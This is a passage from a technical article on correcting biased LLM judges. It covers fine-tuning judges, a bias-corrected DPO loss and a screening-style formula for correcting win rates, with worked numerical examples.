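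Human labels can help improve a judge that fails. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models, gave its judges the human annotators' guidelines and up to eight human-labelled comparisons in the prompt. However, Lee and colleagues found that examples improved agreement for harmlessness but lowered it for summaries and helpfulness.

Fine-tuning can help more when judges misread a particular kind of preference. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked judges to predict which of two answers containing advertising people would prefer, or whether they would rate them equal. Training on human comparisons raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 10 points to 50.5% in one condition and by 19 points to 55.8% in the other. That was 2.4 and 5.4 points higher than the best of eight frontier models that were prompted but not fine-tuned. At these accuracies, the fine-tuned judge would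 still be a poor substitute for people on this task.

### Correcting the training loss and the win rate

A developer can also leave the judge as it is and subtract its measured bias during training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for DPO. The judge labels all $N$ pairs, and people vote on a random $n$ of them. The method estimates how much the judge's labels distort the loss on those $n$ pairs and removes that amount from the total. Xia and colleagues write it for binary judge labels, but the DPO loss is linear in the label, so it extends directly to a soft score $s$. With $z$ as the human vote, the corrected loss is

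$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s_i\,\ell_{1,i}+(1-s_i)\,\ell_{2,i}\big]+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-z_j)\,h_j.$$

Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.85 to each pair in a group where 70% of people prefer answer 1. The average of $s-z$ is then 0.15, and the slope of the corrected loss is $\sigma(h)-0.85+0.15$, which is zero at $\sigma(h)=0.70$. The correction works only if the model makes similar predictions for similar pairs. A model that memorises the human-labelled pairs can lower the second term without limit. If the answers in the human-labelled set come from a different model, the method also has to reweight them.

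The correction needs fewer human votes when the judge agrees with people more often. In the paper's error bound, the part due to human data depends on the judge's rate of disagreement with people divided by $n$, the number of human votes. If the judge disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs, 500 human votes are roughly as useful as 2,000 would be without the judge.

The experiments are encouraging but artificial. The group imitated a judge by flipping 40% of the human labels at random, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. For summaries written at low temperature, plain DPO on the mixture won 65.0% of comparisons against reference summaries, the corrected method won 78.8%, and DPO on entirely true labels won 80.4%. Random flips resemble careless voting more than a shared bias such as a preference for longer text. The group also reported no results for a model trained only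 on the 20% of pairs with restored labels, so it is unclear how much the noisy labels contributed.

A more realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B as the judge and Qwen3-30B in place of people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs, and the correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%. Qwen3-30B also graded the answers, so the gain shows that the method can recover a chosen model's preferences, but not that it can recover people's.

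Human labels can correct the final win rate as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge picks the new model's answer when people prefer it, and $q_0$ the chance that it picks the old model's answer when people prefer that one. If the judge reports a win rate of $\hat p$, the corrected rate is

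$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.7$, a reported win rate of 60% becomes 50% after correction, so the apparent improvement disappears. The two rates must be estimated from human-labelled comparisons, and the uncertainty in those estimates widens the confidence interval. With these values and a reported rate of 30%, about 200 such comparisons are needed to narrow the interval to a width of 0.1, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

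The formula assumes that each comparison has one correct human verdict, so it estimates how often the majority prefers the new model, not how large those majorities are. It also requires $q_1$ and $q_0$ to be accurate for the models being compared. A judge that favours models trained on its own labels will have a higher $q_1$ and a lower $q_0$ for those models than for others, so the developer needs new human votes on those models' answers.
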